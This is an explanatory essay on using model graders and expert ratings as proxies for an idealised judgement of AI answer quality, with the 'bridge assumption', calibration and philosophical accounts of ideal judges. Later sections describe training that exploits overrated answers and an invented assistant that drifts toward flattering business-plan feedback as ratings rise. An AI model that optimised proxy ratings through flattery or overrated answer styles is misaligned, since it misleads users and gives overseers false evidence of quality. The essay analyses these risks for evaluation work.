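# Proxy judgements as stand-ins for an idealised target: the bridge assumption, how it can be tested, and the evidence

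## What are proxy judgements, and what do they stand in for?

A proxy judgement is a verdict people can collect on the quality of some work, which they use because they can't get the verdict they really want. Exam marks are proxy judgements, and so are most evaluations of AI systems that write free text. An open question has no answer key, so a person or a program has to judge each answer, usually with less time and information than would be ideal.

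Suppose a company has built a new version of its assistant for health questions and wants to know whether it gives better answers than the old one. One test question comes from a woman whose calf has been sore since a long flight two days ago. She asks whether to stretch it or rest it. The new version replies with five tidy paragraphs on stretching, fluids and rest. The last adds that calf pain after a flight can mean a blood clot, and that she should see a doctor the same day.

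A language model reads the question and the answer and gives the answer a score of 0.9 out of 1, because it is clear and thorough and mentions the clot. A language model used this way is called a model grader (many papers say "LLM judge"), and its score is S. A clinician then reads the same answer for a couple of minutes and rates it 0.7, because the warning comes late. This rating, Y, is the operational oracle, meaning the best judgement the company collects and treats as its reference.

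Suppose the woman read the first paragraph, stretched for three days and ended up in hospital with a clot in her lung. A panel of suitable doctors with unlimited time, her full history and knowledge of what happened to her might settle on 0.3. This is the idealised judgement, Y\*. Nobody ever observes it, so the 0.3 is invented. S and Y are both proxy judgements for Y\*. The notation comes from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which describes a way to estimate how good a system is from many cheap scores and a few expensive ones.

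### Why companies settle for S and Y

Researchers in medicine use proxy judgements mostly because doctors' time is expensive. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested model graders on AI summaries of patients' records. A clinician needed about 600 seconds to evaluate one summary, while the best grader needed 22 seconds and cost about five cents. Shorter texts take clinicians less time. When Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 American physicians compare pairs of AI answers to clinical questions, the median comparison took 127 seconds. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of marking criteria for one case cost about $29.50 when a clinician wrote it, at $100 an hour, and two cents when a language model did.

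Suppose the company puts 5,000 questions to both versions. At 127 seconds a comparison, clinicians would need about 176 hours, or $17,600 at that hourly rate. At five cents a comparison, the grader would cost $250, and the company could run it again next week on the next version. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, still treat expert review as the reference standard, but note that it cannot keep up with the volume of text that model development produces. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, also keeps physicians as the reference and says that a grader needs to be checked against them separately for each criterion.

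The company can use the scores to measure a system, for instance to report how good the answers are, check them against a release threshold or notice when they get worse. It can also use the scores to change what users receive, by picking the version with the higher average or by training the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes graders as promising for both routine monitoring and repeated refinement. Changing what users receive requires more reliable scores, because training shifts the assistant towards whatever the scores reward, including mistakes.

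### Policies, averages and calibration

For either use, the company cares more about the assistant's general behaviour than about any single reply. The question is called a prompt, X, and the reply an answer, A. The same assistant can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers for each prompt.

Suppose only two answers to the calf question ever occur. One opens by telling the woman to see a doctor today, and the other is the five-paragraph reply with the warning at the end. The old version gives the doctor-first answer on 80% of runs, the new version on only 30%. Here are invented average judgements of each answer, and what they imply for each version:

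| Judgement | Doctor-first answer | Stretching-first answer | Old version (80/20) | New version (30/70) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model grader, S | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Clinician, Y | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Idealised panel, Y\* | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

The clinician's figure for the old version is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. The average value of the policy is this kind of figure averaged over every prompt users send, with more weight on common prompts. In this example, the new version scores higher than the old one with the grader but lower with the clinicians and the panel. The panel's margin is three times the clinicians'.

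The entries in the two answer columns are conditional expectations, or averages within a specified group of cases. If four clinicians rate the stretching-first answer 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, their average is 0.7. In symbols, E[Y | X, A] = 0.7, where E is the average, Y is the clinician rating, and the bar means "given" this prompt X and this answer A.

One can also take the average rating of answers with a given score, which is the idea behind calibration. The company pays clinicians to rate a small sample of answers that the grader has already scored. Suppose answers scored 0.9 get an average clinician rating of 0.7, and those scored 0.6 get 0.55. Then f(0.9) = 0.7 and f(0.6) = 0.55, where f is a function that predicts the clinician rating from the score. The company can use f to replace the raw scores of all the answers the clinicians didn't rate. Landesberg and Narayan fit f as a curve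 that never falls as the score rises and whose average prediction matches the average label in the sample. They can also include the length of the answer as an input, since graders often favour long ones. In their test on 5,000 chatbot prompts and five policies, labelling 5% of the prompts reduced the cost from $55 to about $4 and still put 99% of pairs of policies in the right order (94% on average across all the sample sizes and labelling rates they tried). But a rising curve based on the score alone could not correct the calf example, because the better answer there has the lower score. An f that fits one policy may also not fit another.

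### Four kinds of accuracy

The claim that a grader "agrees with experts" can mean at least four things. The grader may give the same verdict as the expert on single answers. Its scores may correlate with the expert's, so that the two tend to rise and fall together. It may rank whole systems correctly. Or it may get the levels right, so that a system whose true average is 0.6 gets an average score of 0.6.

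These come apart more easily than one might expect. Suppose a clinician rates three answers from each version, this time preferring the new one, and four imaginary graders score the same six answers:

| | Old version | Average | New version | Average | Exact matches | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6 | | |
| Generous grader | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |
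| Jumbled grader | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 of 6 | −0.92 |
| Tilted grader | 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 of 6 | 0.92 |
| Grader with one bad miss | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.4 | 5 of 6 | 0.53 |

The generous grader adds 0.1 to every score. Its correlation is perfect and it picks the right version, but it never matches the clinician's scores and both levels are too high. The jumbled grader gets the individual answers almost exactly backwards, but both averages are right, so its ranking and levels are too. The tilted grader adds 0.2 to the old version's answers. It picks the wrong version despite a correlation of 0.92. The grader with one bad miss also picks the wrong version, although it matches the clinician on five of the six answers.

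Real graders show the same splits. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 model graders correlated at 0.80 or higher with human ratings, but only 27 of those also passed a test of whether they agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had model graders re-judge 4,000 head-to-head comparisons of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The grader that agreed best with the votes, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a kappa of only 0.30 but ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a tau of 0.89. Presumably most of its disagreements with single voters cancelled out over many comparisons.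 Disagreements don't always cancel out, though, and GPT-6 Luna had a tau of 0.17 on the same comparisons.

Levels can go wrong while the order survives. Landesberg and Narayan included a policy that they had instructed to give poor, confusing answers, and the calibrated scores overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their account this did not change its place in the ranking. A grader can also get only part of the ranking right. The graders that Feng and colleagues tried mostly chose the same best system as the physicians, but they ordered the others differently and exaggerated the margins. (The winner was OpenEvidence, a clinical tool whose maker supplied the questions and sent out the surveys.)

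The kind of accuracy proxy judgements need depends on their use. Choosing between two versions of a system requires a correct ranking, while applying a release threshold requires correct absolute scores. Catching a single dangerous reply requires the proxy to agree with the target on individual answers. Systems are easier to rank correctly when they differ widely in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search engines, leaves open whether graders can detect small but meaningful differences between systems that are all good.

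Some graders come close to expert judgements both on individual cases and in their overall assessment. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader gave the same classification as the physician reference on 93.1% of real exchanges between surgical patients and an AI system, and its overall assessment of the system was also similar. Pakull and colleagues got a much worse result with German hospital texts, where replacing the experts with graders changed the winner in 41.7% of pairwise comparisons.

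### Two links, and whose oracle

All of these results concern the link from S to Y, which is how well a grader reproduces a label that somebody collected. The company's question also involves a second link, from Y to Y\*, which is how well that label reproduces the idealised judgement. Buying more labels can test the first link but not the second, because Y\* cannot be bought. The bridge assumption is Landesberg and Narayan's name for the claim that the second link holds on average.

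A single expert's rating can reasonably be treated as a proxy because experts can disagree widely about the same case. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk, and their agreement with an adjudicated reference ranged from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.93. Classifying patients, though, is a different task from rating AI answers. Law examiners also disagree. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a benchmark for German legal reasoning, cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average.

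Averaging over more raters reduces this kind of scatter, but it doesn't remove a bias the raters share. If every clinician skims the calf answer in two minutes and gives credit for the warning in the last paragraph, the average rating from a thousand of them will still be 0.7, where the panel would give 0.3. A grader that reproduced their ratings perfectly would also be off by 0.4.

Disagreement is hard to interpret for the same reason. In Han and Kim's data, three graders from different companies all disagreed with the user's vote in 15.8% of the comparisons where each picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. With only one vote per comparison, we can't tell whether the graders share a bias or the voter picked the worse answer.

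The word "oracle" only names whatever a given study treats as its reference, so the oracle in one study can be a proxy in another. Croxford and colleagues used the median score of seven clinicians as the reference, and Han and Kim used a single user's vote. In Landesberg and Narayan's main experiment, the oracle was a language model, GPT-5, standing in for human raters, and the grader was a smaller model that cost about a sixteenth as much. In the physician study by Feng and colleagues, the later GPT-5.5 was one of the graders being tested, and its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the physicians' (an average tau of −0.20).

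Mixing up the two roles can make a grader look better than it is. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders could tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. For one of their two datasets, clinicians wrote the criteria behind the "clinician" reference, but GPT-4.1 applied them to produce the verdicts. Graders that used the same criteria scored 0.85 to 0.93 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the researchers set that result aside as circular. Every other combination of grader, instructions and dataset scored between 0.49 and 0.66.

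## Is there a fact about what an ideal judge would say?

The bridge assumption presupposes that the idealised judgement, Y\*, has some value to compare Y with. This is sometimes easy to accept. If a reply gives the wrong dose of a drug, the dose is wrong whether or not anyone notices, and a panel with more time and information is more likely to notice. It's harder to say how much a warning in the last paragraph should lower a reply's score on a scale from 0 to 1. More time doesn't obviously help the panel find the right number, because there may be no right number until the panel chooses one.

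Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, illustrates this difference with an example he credits to the philosopher David Enoch. The ideal judge of the time is whoever gets the time right, so we can check a candidate against a clock. If an answer is good only because an ideal judge would call it good, we have no independent standard to check candidates against and must pick the judge some other way. Rating answers to health questions usually involves both kinds of judging.

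### How philosophers have defined the ideal

Moral philosophers have often defined "good" or "right" by what somebody would think under better conditions. They differ over which conditions to improve and whose opinion to start from.

Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, argues that calling an act right means roughly that any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer, who isn't modelled on a particular person, knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine every one of them vividly, and is impartial, calm, consistent and otherwise like a normal person. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that this account leaves room for real moral disagreement, presumably because two people who disagree are making rival claims about the same observer. But requiring every ideal observer to approve is a weak point, because if two of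 them reacted differently to an act, it would be neither right nor wrong.

Full-information accounts start from one person and ask what is good for her. Brandt (1979), in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, treated the fully informed self as an adviser to the actual self. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk but is dehydrated and would do better with clear fluids. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. For AI answers, we can likewise ask which reply a fully informed version of the woman with the sore calf would want her actual, worried self to read. It makes little sense to ask which reply she would want for herself, because if she knew everything she wouldn't need one.

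In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) mainly idealised consistency. In his method, people start from the judgements they make calmly and without a personal stake, look for principles that fit them, and revise either until the two agree. He called the result reflective equilibrium. For example, a clinician might believe that every reply should open with the most dangerous possibility. When she notices that replies about headaches would all open with brain tumours, she limits her rule to dangers that are reasonably likely and changes some of her earlier ratings.

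*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a future AI far more capable than people, derived from humanity as a whole. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky's AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the method as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species.

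He expected a person's extrapolated wishes to be messy. They may be unpredictable, which he calls "spread", or contradict each other, which he calls "muddle". For example, someone might reject a banana if given one and complain if not. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wishes to the person as she is now.

Yudkowsky's proposal is an example of indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the value U(w) of a possible world w is how good the writer would judge w to be after ideal reflection. This has the same form as Y\*, with worlds in place of answers. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the idea precise enough for a machine. He started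 with one specific person in a hypothetical situation, with a computer to help her reflect, and defined the goal as whatever value a certain program would output if somebody ran it for an extremely long time. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

These accounts would choose very different judges for the calf question: an all-knowing stranger, the woman herself, a clinician who has reconciled her ratings with her principles, all of humanity, or one person with a very large computer. I can't predict any better than anyone else what they would say about tone or length, but they would probably all want the answer to mention the clot first.

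### Why the ideal judges might not agree

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, both doubt that one person could be fully informed in the way these accounts need. Sobel argues that a person would have to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them fairly. Living one after the other isn't enough, because some experiences depend on not having had others. A former film star can't find out what village life is like for a woman who has never left the village. Sobel also considers wiping the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but sees little reason to trust a verdict reached just after that process. Rosati adds that what people take from an experience depends on their character. Appreciating every possible life would require traits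 that one person couldn't have all together, and someone changed enough to appreciate them all might no longer be an adviser whom the original person has reason to trust.

Rating a reply about calf pain requires much less than this, but it raises a milder version of the problem. Judges who know about the clot will look for the warning and find it at once, while the woman may stop reading after the first paragraph. Their knowledge makes it harder for them to read the reply as she would. The panel therefore needs to include some patients or have evidence about how patients read such replies.

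Carlsmith's main worry is that there are many ways to idealise a person, and they may give different results. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. She might call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel but would call it insight afterwards. Two copies of her might also end up with different values because they read the same books in a different order.

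It's not clear what could pick out the right procedure. Even full information, which looks like a neutral standard, doesn't tell people how to weigh two things they care about. If people's present views on how to reflect decide the matter, nobody can be mistaken about how to reflect, and many people have no settled view. If their idealised views decide it, the definition is circular, and almost any procedure could pass, since a thoroughly brainwashed person will approve of the brainwashing. There is also no natural place to stop idealising. Carlsmith asks why the standard should be ten copies of someone thinking for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies.

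Even if all the procedures gave the same answer, Carlsmith doubts that it would bind anyone. He describes "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to build intricate patterns of light whose appeal the present Joe can't understand. The present Joe would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but that is just one more fact about him, and he still has to choose whether to defer to it. A company would face a similar choice if an ideal panel preferred the new version of its assistant for reasons that nobody at the company could follow.

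### Accepting a range, or stating a procedure

Some of these disagreements may do little harm. Carlsmith accepts that idealised selves who disagree about much could still agree that certain things are mistakes, such as devoting one's life to eating bricks. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on such partial agreement. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, the AI acts only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agree. Where those wishes diverge, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open. He also wanted it to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to cause one, especially when the reasons are hard to explain to people today.

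An evaluation can accept a range of values for Y\*. Suppose defensible panels would rate the doctor-first answer anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9 and the stretching-first answer anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. The old version gives the doctor-first answer 80% of the time and the new version 30%, so their average ratings differ by half the gap between the two answers' ratings. The old version is therefore better by at least 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15 under any of these panels, and the company can keep it without settling whether there is a fact about what an ideal judge would say. But the old version's own average ranges from 0.68 to 0.82, so if the release threshold is 0.7, whether it passes depends on the panel.

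The company can instead define Y\* by a stated procedure, such as what five particular specialists would conclude after two hours with the full record. Then there is a fact about Y\*, just as there is a fact about how long a kettle would take to boil. If the specialists might reach different conclusions on different days, Y\* varies too, and the bridge assumption concerns its average. This definition answers the worry about circularity, but it makes the procedure's verdict correct by definition. If all five specialists learned the same outdated rule, the verdict they reach with it is still Y\*. If the company finds out and changes the procedure, it also changes the target, and evidence about the old target may not carry over to the new one.

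### When one rater accepts two ratings

Raters often face a small version of this problem. A clinician asked whether the stretching-first reply is safe might find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, because the reply does tell the woman to see a doctor but she may not read that far. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can come from missing context or from a vague word such as "safe". It differs from disagreement between raters because a single careful rater can find more than one answer reasonable.

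Most rating forms make her pick one option anyway, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. Their alternative is a response set, where she ticks every option she finds reasonable. With "yes" and "no" as the options, she can tick yes, no or both. Forced choice turns these three possibilities into two, and the lost information can matter. In this invented example, raters judge whether two comments are toxic, and those who accept both options choose at random when they have to pick one:

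| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Pick "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Comment 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

A moderator who wants to remove anything that at least half the raters could reasonably call toxic should remove only Comment 2, but the forced choices don't distinguish the two comments. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, one can recover response sets from forced choices only if the form includes instructions for what to do when several options fit. Adding a "maybe" option for such cases would meet this condition.

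To see how much this affects the choice of a grader, they had eight commercial models rate items in 11 tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model rated every item ten times in each format. The researchers then picked the best grader for each task according to various measures of agreement with people, some based on forced choices and others on response sets. Finally, they checked how well the chosen graders did two practical jobs, matching people's filtering decisions and estimating how common a property was.

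The usual forced-choice method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight graders on toxicity. But Mistral Small was the best of the eight at filtering, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. Rankings can change like this because graders and people handle doubtful cases differently. If undecided people mostly click "not toxic" and an undecided model mostly answers "toxic", they will seem to disagree about comments they see in the same way. A grader can also match people's clicks while differing from them about what is reasonable. The problem didn't arise in one task, on whether one sentence follows from another, where the grader that did best on a standard forced-choice measure was also best at estimating how common the property was.

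The 30% figure depends on assumptions about the human raters, because the datasets contained only their forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of probabilities that a person who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They took this range from the models' behaviour, and people may behave differently. So the experiment gives good reason to worry about forced choice, but not a good estimate of how often it leads evaluators to the wrong grader. Finding out for a particular task needn't take many ratings. In their simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to choose graders almost as well as with complete response sets.

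Response sets give the company a more informative Y, but someone still has to decide what to do with a comment that can reasonably be rated either toxic or not toxic. Guerdan and colleagues leave this to whoever uses the grader. A children's forum moderator might remove all such comments, while an archivist might keep them. Raters could reflect longer and still not settle this, because the answer depends on what the ratings are for.

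### Whose judgement counts

Groups of raters can also disagree. Guerdan and colleagues point to a "perspectivist" movement in language research, which treats such disagreement as information to preserve, although some of it comes from inattention and other mistakes. Idealisation should remove the mistakes. If patients like the stretching-first reply more than doctors do because they don't know how dangerous a clot is, telling them would narrow the gap. But some differences come from what people value or have lived through, and those may remain however well informed people are.

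If they do, the value of Y\* depends on how much weight each group gets. Imagine two replies to a question about end-of-life care, and two religious groups that make up 80% and 20% of users. These are their invented ratings after full reflection:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Average by population | Average with equal weight per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
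| Reply B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Reply A wins if every user counts equally, but Reply B wins if every group counts equally. Firth's impartial observer doesn't settle which rule to use, since each is impartial in its own way. Yudkowsky would also consider how strongly people feel. On his proposal, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. A rating scale from 0 to 1 records such differences poorly, because two people who both give 0.2 may care to very different degrees.

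A company that recruits whichever raters are available has also chosen weights, probably without meaning to. For some questions, dividing the work makes more sense than averaging the raters' answers. Clinicians know more about whether a reply is medically safe, and patients know more about whether they understood it, so the company could ask each group only about what it knows best and then decide how to combine the answers.

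### What a usable definition of Y\* has to state

For the health assistant, a definition might look like this:

| | What Y\* assumes |
| --- | --- |
| Judges | Three emergency doctors, two general practitioners and two patients who have had similar symptoms |
| Information | The question, the reply, the patient's full record and current medical guidelines, but not what happened to her afterwards |
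| Time | Up to two hours per reply, and longer if anyone's rating is still changing |
| Procedure | Each judge rates alone against written criteria, then they discuss their reasons, then each rates again alone |
| Disagreement | The average of the final ratings is Y\*, but the company also reports the spread and reviews any reply that two judges call dangerous |

Another company could reasonably choose differently on every line. Unlike the panel in the calf example, this one doesn't know how things turned out. Knowing the outcome can reveal harm that the judges would otherwise miss, but it can also make them too hard on a sensible reply that happened to precede a rare complication. Discussion lets judges correct each other's mistakes, but a confident doctor may also talk the patients out of a fair complaint. The example therefore includes ratings from both before and after the discussion.

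The definition should also specify which patients the judges have in mind. Many people could send the same message about a sore calf, and most of them won't have a clot. A reply that suits one may be wrong for another, so the average depends on who is likely to be asking.

The company should write all this down before it sees any ratings. Otherwise it could look through several defensible panels and pick the one that prefers its new version.

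## What does the bridge assumption claim?

Landesberg and Narayan put the bridge assumption at the head of their list of assumptions, under the label A0. It is an equation:

E[Y\* | X, A] = E[Y | X, A]

The right-hand side is the average label that answer A to prompt X would get if the company could ask everyone it might use as a rater. The left-hand side is the average idealised judgement of the same answer. The equation has to hold for every prompt and every answer.

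The gap between the two sides is the bridge error, b(X, A) = E[Y\* | X, A] − E[Y | X, A]. The assumption is false if this error is nonzero for even one answer. In the calf example, the clinicians and the panel both give the doctor-first answer 0.9, so its bridge error is zero. The panel gives the stretching-first answer 0.3 and the clinicians give it 0.7, so its bridge error is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A negative error means that the clinicians rate the answer too highly.

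Landesberg and Narayan also state the assumption in words: Y is close enough to Y\* that optimising for Y approximates optimising for Y\*. This is looser than the equation. If clinicians rated every answer exactly 0.1 too high, the equation would fail everywhere, but the answer with the highest Y would still have the highest Y\*.

They don't try to establish either version. They say choosing Y is a governance question outside their statistical framework and requires domain expertise and construct validity audits (checks on whether a label measures the quality it is named after). Their main experiment couldn't have tested the assumption, because it included no better judgement to compare with its GPT-5 oracle.

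For some purposes the assumption is true by definition. If the company only wants to know how much users like its answers, their ratings are the target. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) includes a proof that, in this kind of case, scoring a system against one rater at a time gives an unbiased estimate of its value to raters. The assumption matters when the company wants to know something that raters can get wrong.

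### Noise and bias

Single ratings can be wrong without violating the assumption, because the equation only concerns averages. If a panel gives an answer 0.7 and five clinicians rate it 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, only one clinician agrees with the panel, but the clinicians' average is also 0.7. Averaging shrinks independent errors but not a shared bias. If single ratings are typically off by 0.2 and their errors are independent, the average over 5,000 answers is typically off by only 0.2/√5000, or about 0.003.

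*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) draws the same distinction for criminal justice, where rearrest is a common proxy for reoffending. Random errors in a proxy label still allow unbiased estimates of causal effects. If the errors are systematic, a model may predict rearrest well but reoffending badly. For example, police who patrol one neighbourhood more heavily may arrest its residents more often for the same behaviour.

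Errors from careless rating can look like noise but not average out to zero. If one rating in ten is a random click, and these clicks average 0.5, an answer that deserves 0.9 gets an average of 0.86, and one that deserves 0.3 gets 0.32. The equation fails for both answers, but the ranking of policies stays the same because every average moves a tenth of the way towards 0.5.

### Bridge error and transport error

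For most answers the company has neither Y\* nor Y, only the calibrated score f(S, X). Write V\* for the average idealised judgement of a policy's answers. If the company uses the average calibrated score as its estimate of V\*, it is off by V\* − E[f(S, X)]. Adding and subtracting the average label, E[Y], splits this error into two parts:

V\* − E[f(S, X)] = E[Y\* − Y] + E[Y − f(S, X)]

All averages are over the prompts users send and this policy's answers. E[Y\* − Y] is the policy's average bridge error. E[Y − f(S, X)] is its transport error, the average difference between the labels and the calibrated scores.

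For the new version of the health assistant, the clinicians' average is 0.76 and the panel's is 0.48. If the calibrated scores averaged 0.80, the total error would be 0.48 − 0.80 = −0.32, made up of a bridge error of 0.48 − 0.76 = −0.28 and a transport error of 0.76 − 0.80 = −0.04. The company can measure the transport error by having clinicians rate a sample of the new version's answers, which is the idea behind Landesberg and Narayan's residual test. It can then correct its estimate to 0.76. But it can't detect the bridge error, which is seven times as large, by collecting more clinician ratings.

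Economists have studied a similar problem. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) predict a policy's long-term effects from several short-term outcomes and work out the bias that results when each of their key assumptions fails. They applied this to a job training experiment in California, where employment in the first six quarters could stand in for nine years of results. They could check the prediction against the actual nine-year results, but nobody can check a prediction of Y\* this way.

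*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) presents a framework called Bridge, which detects and reduces discrepancies between model graders and whatever reference the user chooses. Despite its name, it doesn't address bridge error, because it works on the link from S to Y and takes the reference as given.

### Weaker versions of the assumption

Few uses of Y need the equation to hold for every prompt and answer. Two weaker versions are enough for many purposes:

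| Version | What has to be true | What the company can learn from average labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every answer | Bridge error is zero for every prompt and answer | Levels and rankings for any policies, on any group of prompts |
| One policy | Bridge error averages zero over that policy's answers | That policy's level, and so whether it passes a release threshold |
| Equal across policies | Average bridge error is the same for all the policies compared | Differences and rankings, but not levels |

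If bridge error is zero for every answer, it averages zero for every policy. If it averages zero for each of the policies compared, its average is the same for all of them. The converses do not hold, because errors can cancel to an average of zero without each being zero, and averages can be equal without being zero.

The average error can be zero even when individual ratings are wrong, if the errors cancel. If clinicians overrate half of a policy's answers by 0.2 and underrate the other half by 0.2, their average rating of the policy is still correct. But the next update to the policy may increase the share of answers they overrate, and their average rating would then be too high.

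Bridge error that is equal across policies has the same effect as the generous grader's extra 0.1. The differences between policies are right, but the levels may be wrong. Bridge error is equal when it depends only on the prompt and all the policies face the same prompts. For instance, clinicians might grade every answer about back pain too generously, but this raises every policy's average score by the same amount.

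A ranking can also be right when all three versions of the assumption fail. The true difference between two policies is the difference in their average labels plus the difference in their average bridge errors. In the calf example, the average bridge error is −0.08 for the old version and −0.28 for the new one. The clinicians' labels favour the old version by 0.10 and the bridge errors add 0.20, so the true difference is 0.30. The clinicians would pick the wrong version only if the bridge errors favoured the new one by more than 0.10.

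### How much choosing by Y can cost

A company can also tolerate some bridge error if it knows how large the error could be. Suppose it is never more than e, in either direction, on any answer that the candidate policies can give. Let V be a policy's average label, P the policy with the highest V, and Q the policy with the highest V\*. The company picks P and would ideally have picked Q. Since no answer's bridge error exceeds e, V and V\* can't differ by more than e for any candidate, so:

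V\*(P) ≥ V(P) − e ≥ V(Q) − e ≥ V\*(Q) − 2e

The middle step holds because P has the highest average label. Choosing by Y therefore gives an average Y\* at most 2e below the best available. The shortfall can come close to this limit. With e = 0.1, P might have an average label of 0.71 and an idealised average of 0.61, while Q has 0.70 and 0.80. The company would pick P because its average label is 0.01 higher, even though its idealised average is 0.19 lower.

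The limit overstates the possible loss when all the errors have the same sign. If bridge error always lies between −0.4 and 0, the same steps give a maximum loss of 0.4 instead of 0.8, because an error shared by all the candidates doesn't affect the choice. *STARC* (2023) develops related bounds for systems that act in an environment over many steps. It defines distances between reward functions, which are rules for scoring what a system does. These distances limit how much a system can lose by optimising one reward function when another is the real goal.

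The bound depends heavily on which answers the candidates can give. When the company is choosing between two finished versions, only the answers those two give matter. When it trains the assistant, the bound has to cover every answer that training can reach, including styles that nobody has rated yet. If clinicians overrate one kind of answer by 0.5 and the assistant gives it once in 1,000 replies, this adds only 0.0005 to the average error, which nobody would notice. If training then makes that kind of answer the standard reply, the average error becomes 0.5. This is a realistic worry because training favours highly rated answers, including overrated ones.

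A good correlation between Y and Y\* on existing answers doesn't rule this out. In experiments from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), agents often pursued a proxy reward to the detriment of the true one, even when the two had a significant positive correlation. The correlation also depended on which situations an agent got into, so the researchers measured it both for agents less than 1% of the way through training and for those that had reached the highest proxy reward.

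### A perfect grader and a worse assistant

Consider an assistant that comments on people's business plans and collects their ratings. Some of its answers are flattering, and others are candid about a plan's main weakness. On average, users rate the flattering answers 0.8 and the candid ones 0.7. With enough time and good advice, they would rate them 0.5 and 0.7. The old version flatters 10% of the time and the new one 60%. All these figures are invented, and they give the following averages:

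| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User ratings, Y | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Idealised judgements, Y\* | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Bridge error | −0.03 | −0.18 |

A grader that perfectly predicts the average user rating, 0.8 for flattering answers and 0.7 for candid ones, would pass every check against Y. It would have no transport error on either version, predict both versions' average ratings correctly, and give the higher score to the version users rate higher. A company relying on this grader would release the new version, which raises the average rating by 0.05 but lowers the average idealised judgement by 0.10. (Statisticians call a similar reversal the surrogate paradox.) If training continued until every answer was flattering, Y would reach 0.80 and Y\* would fall to 0.50.

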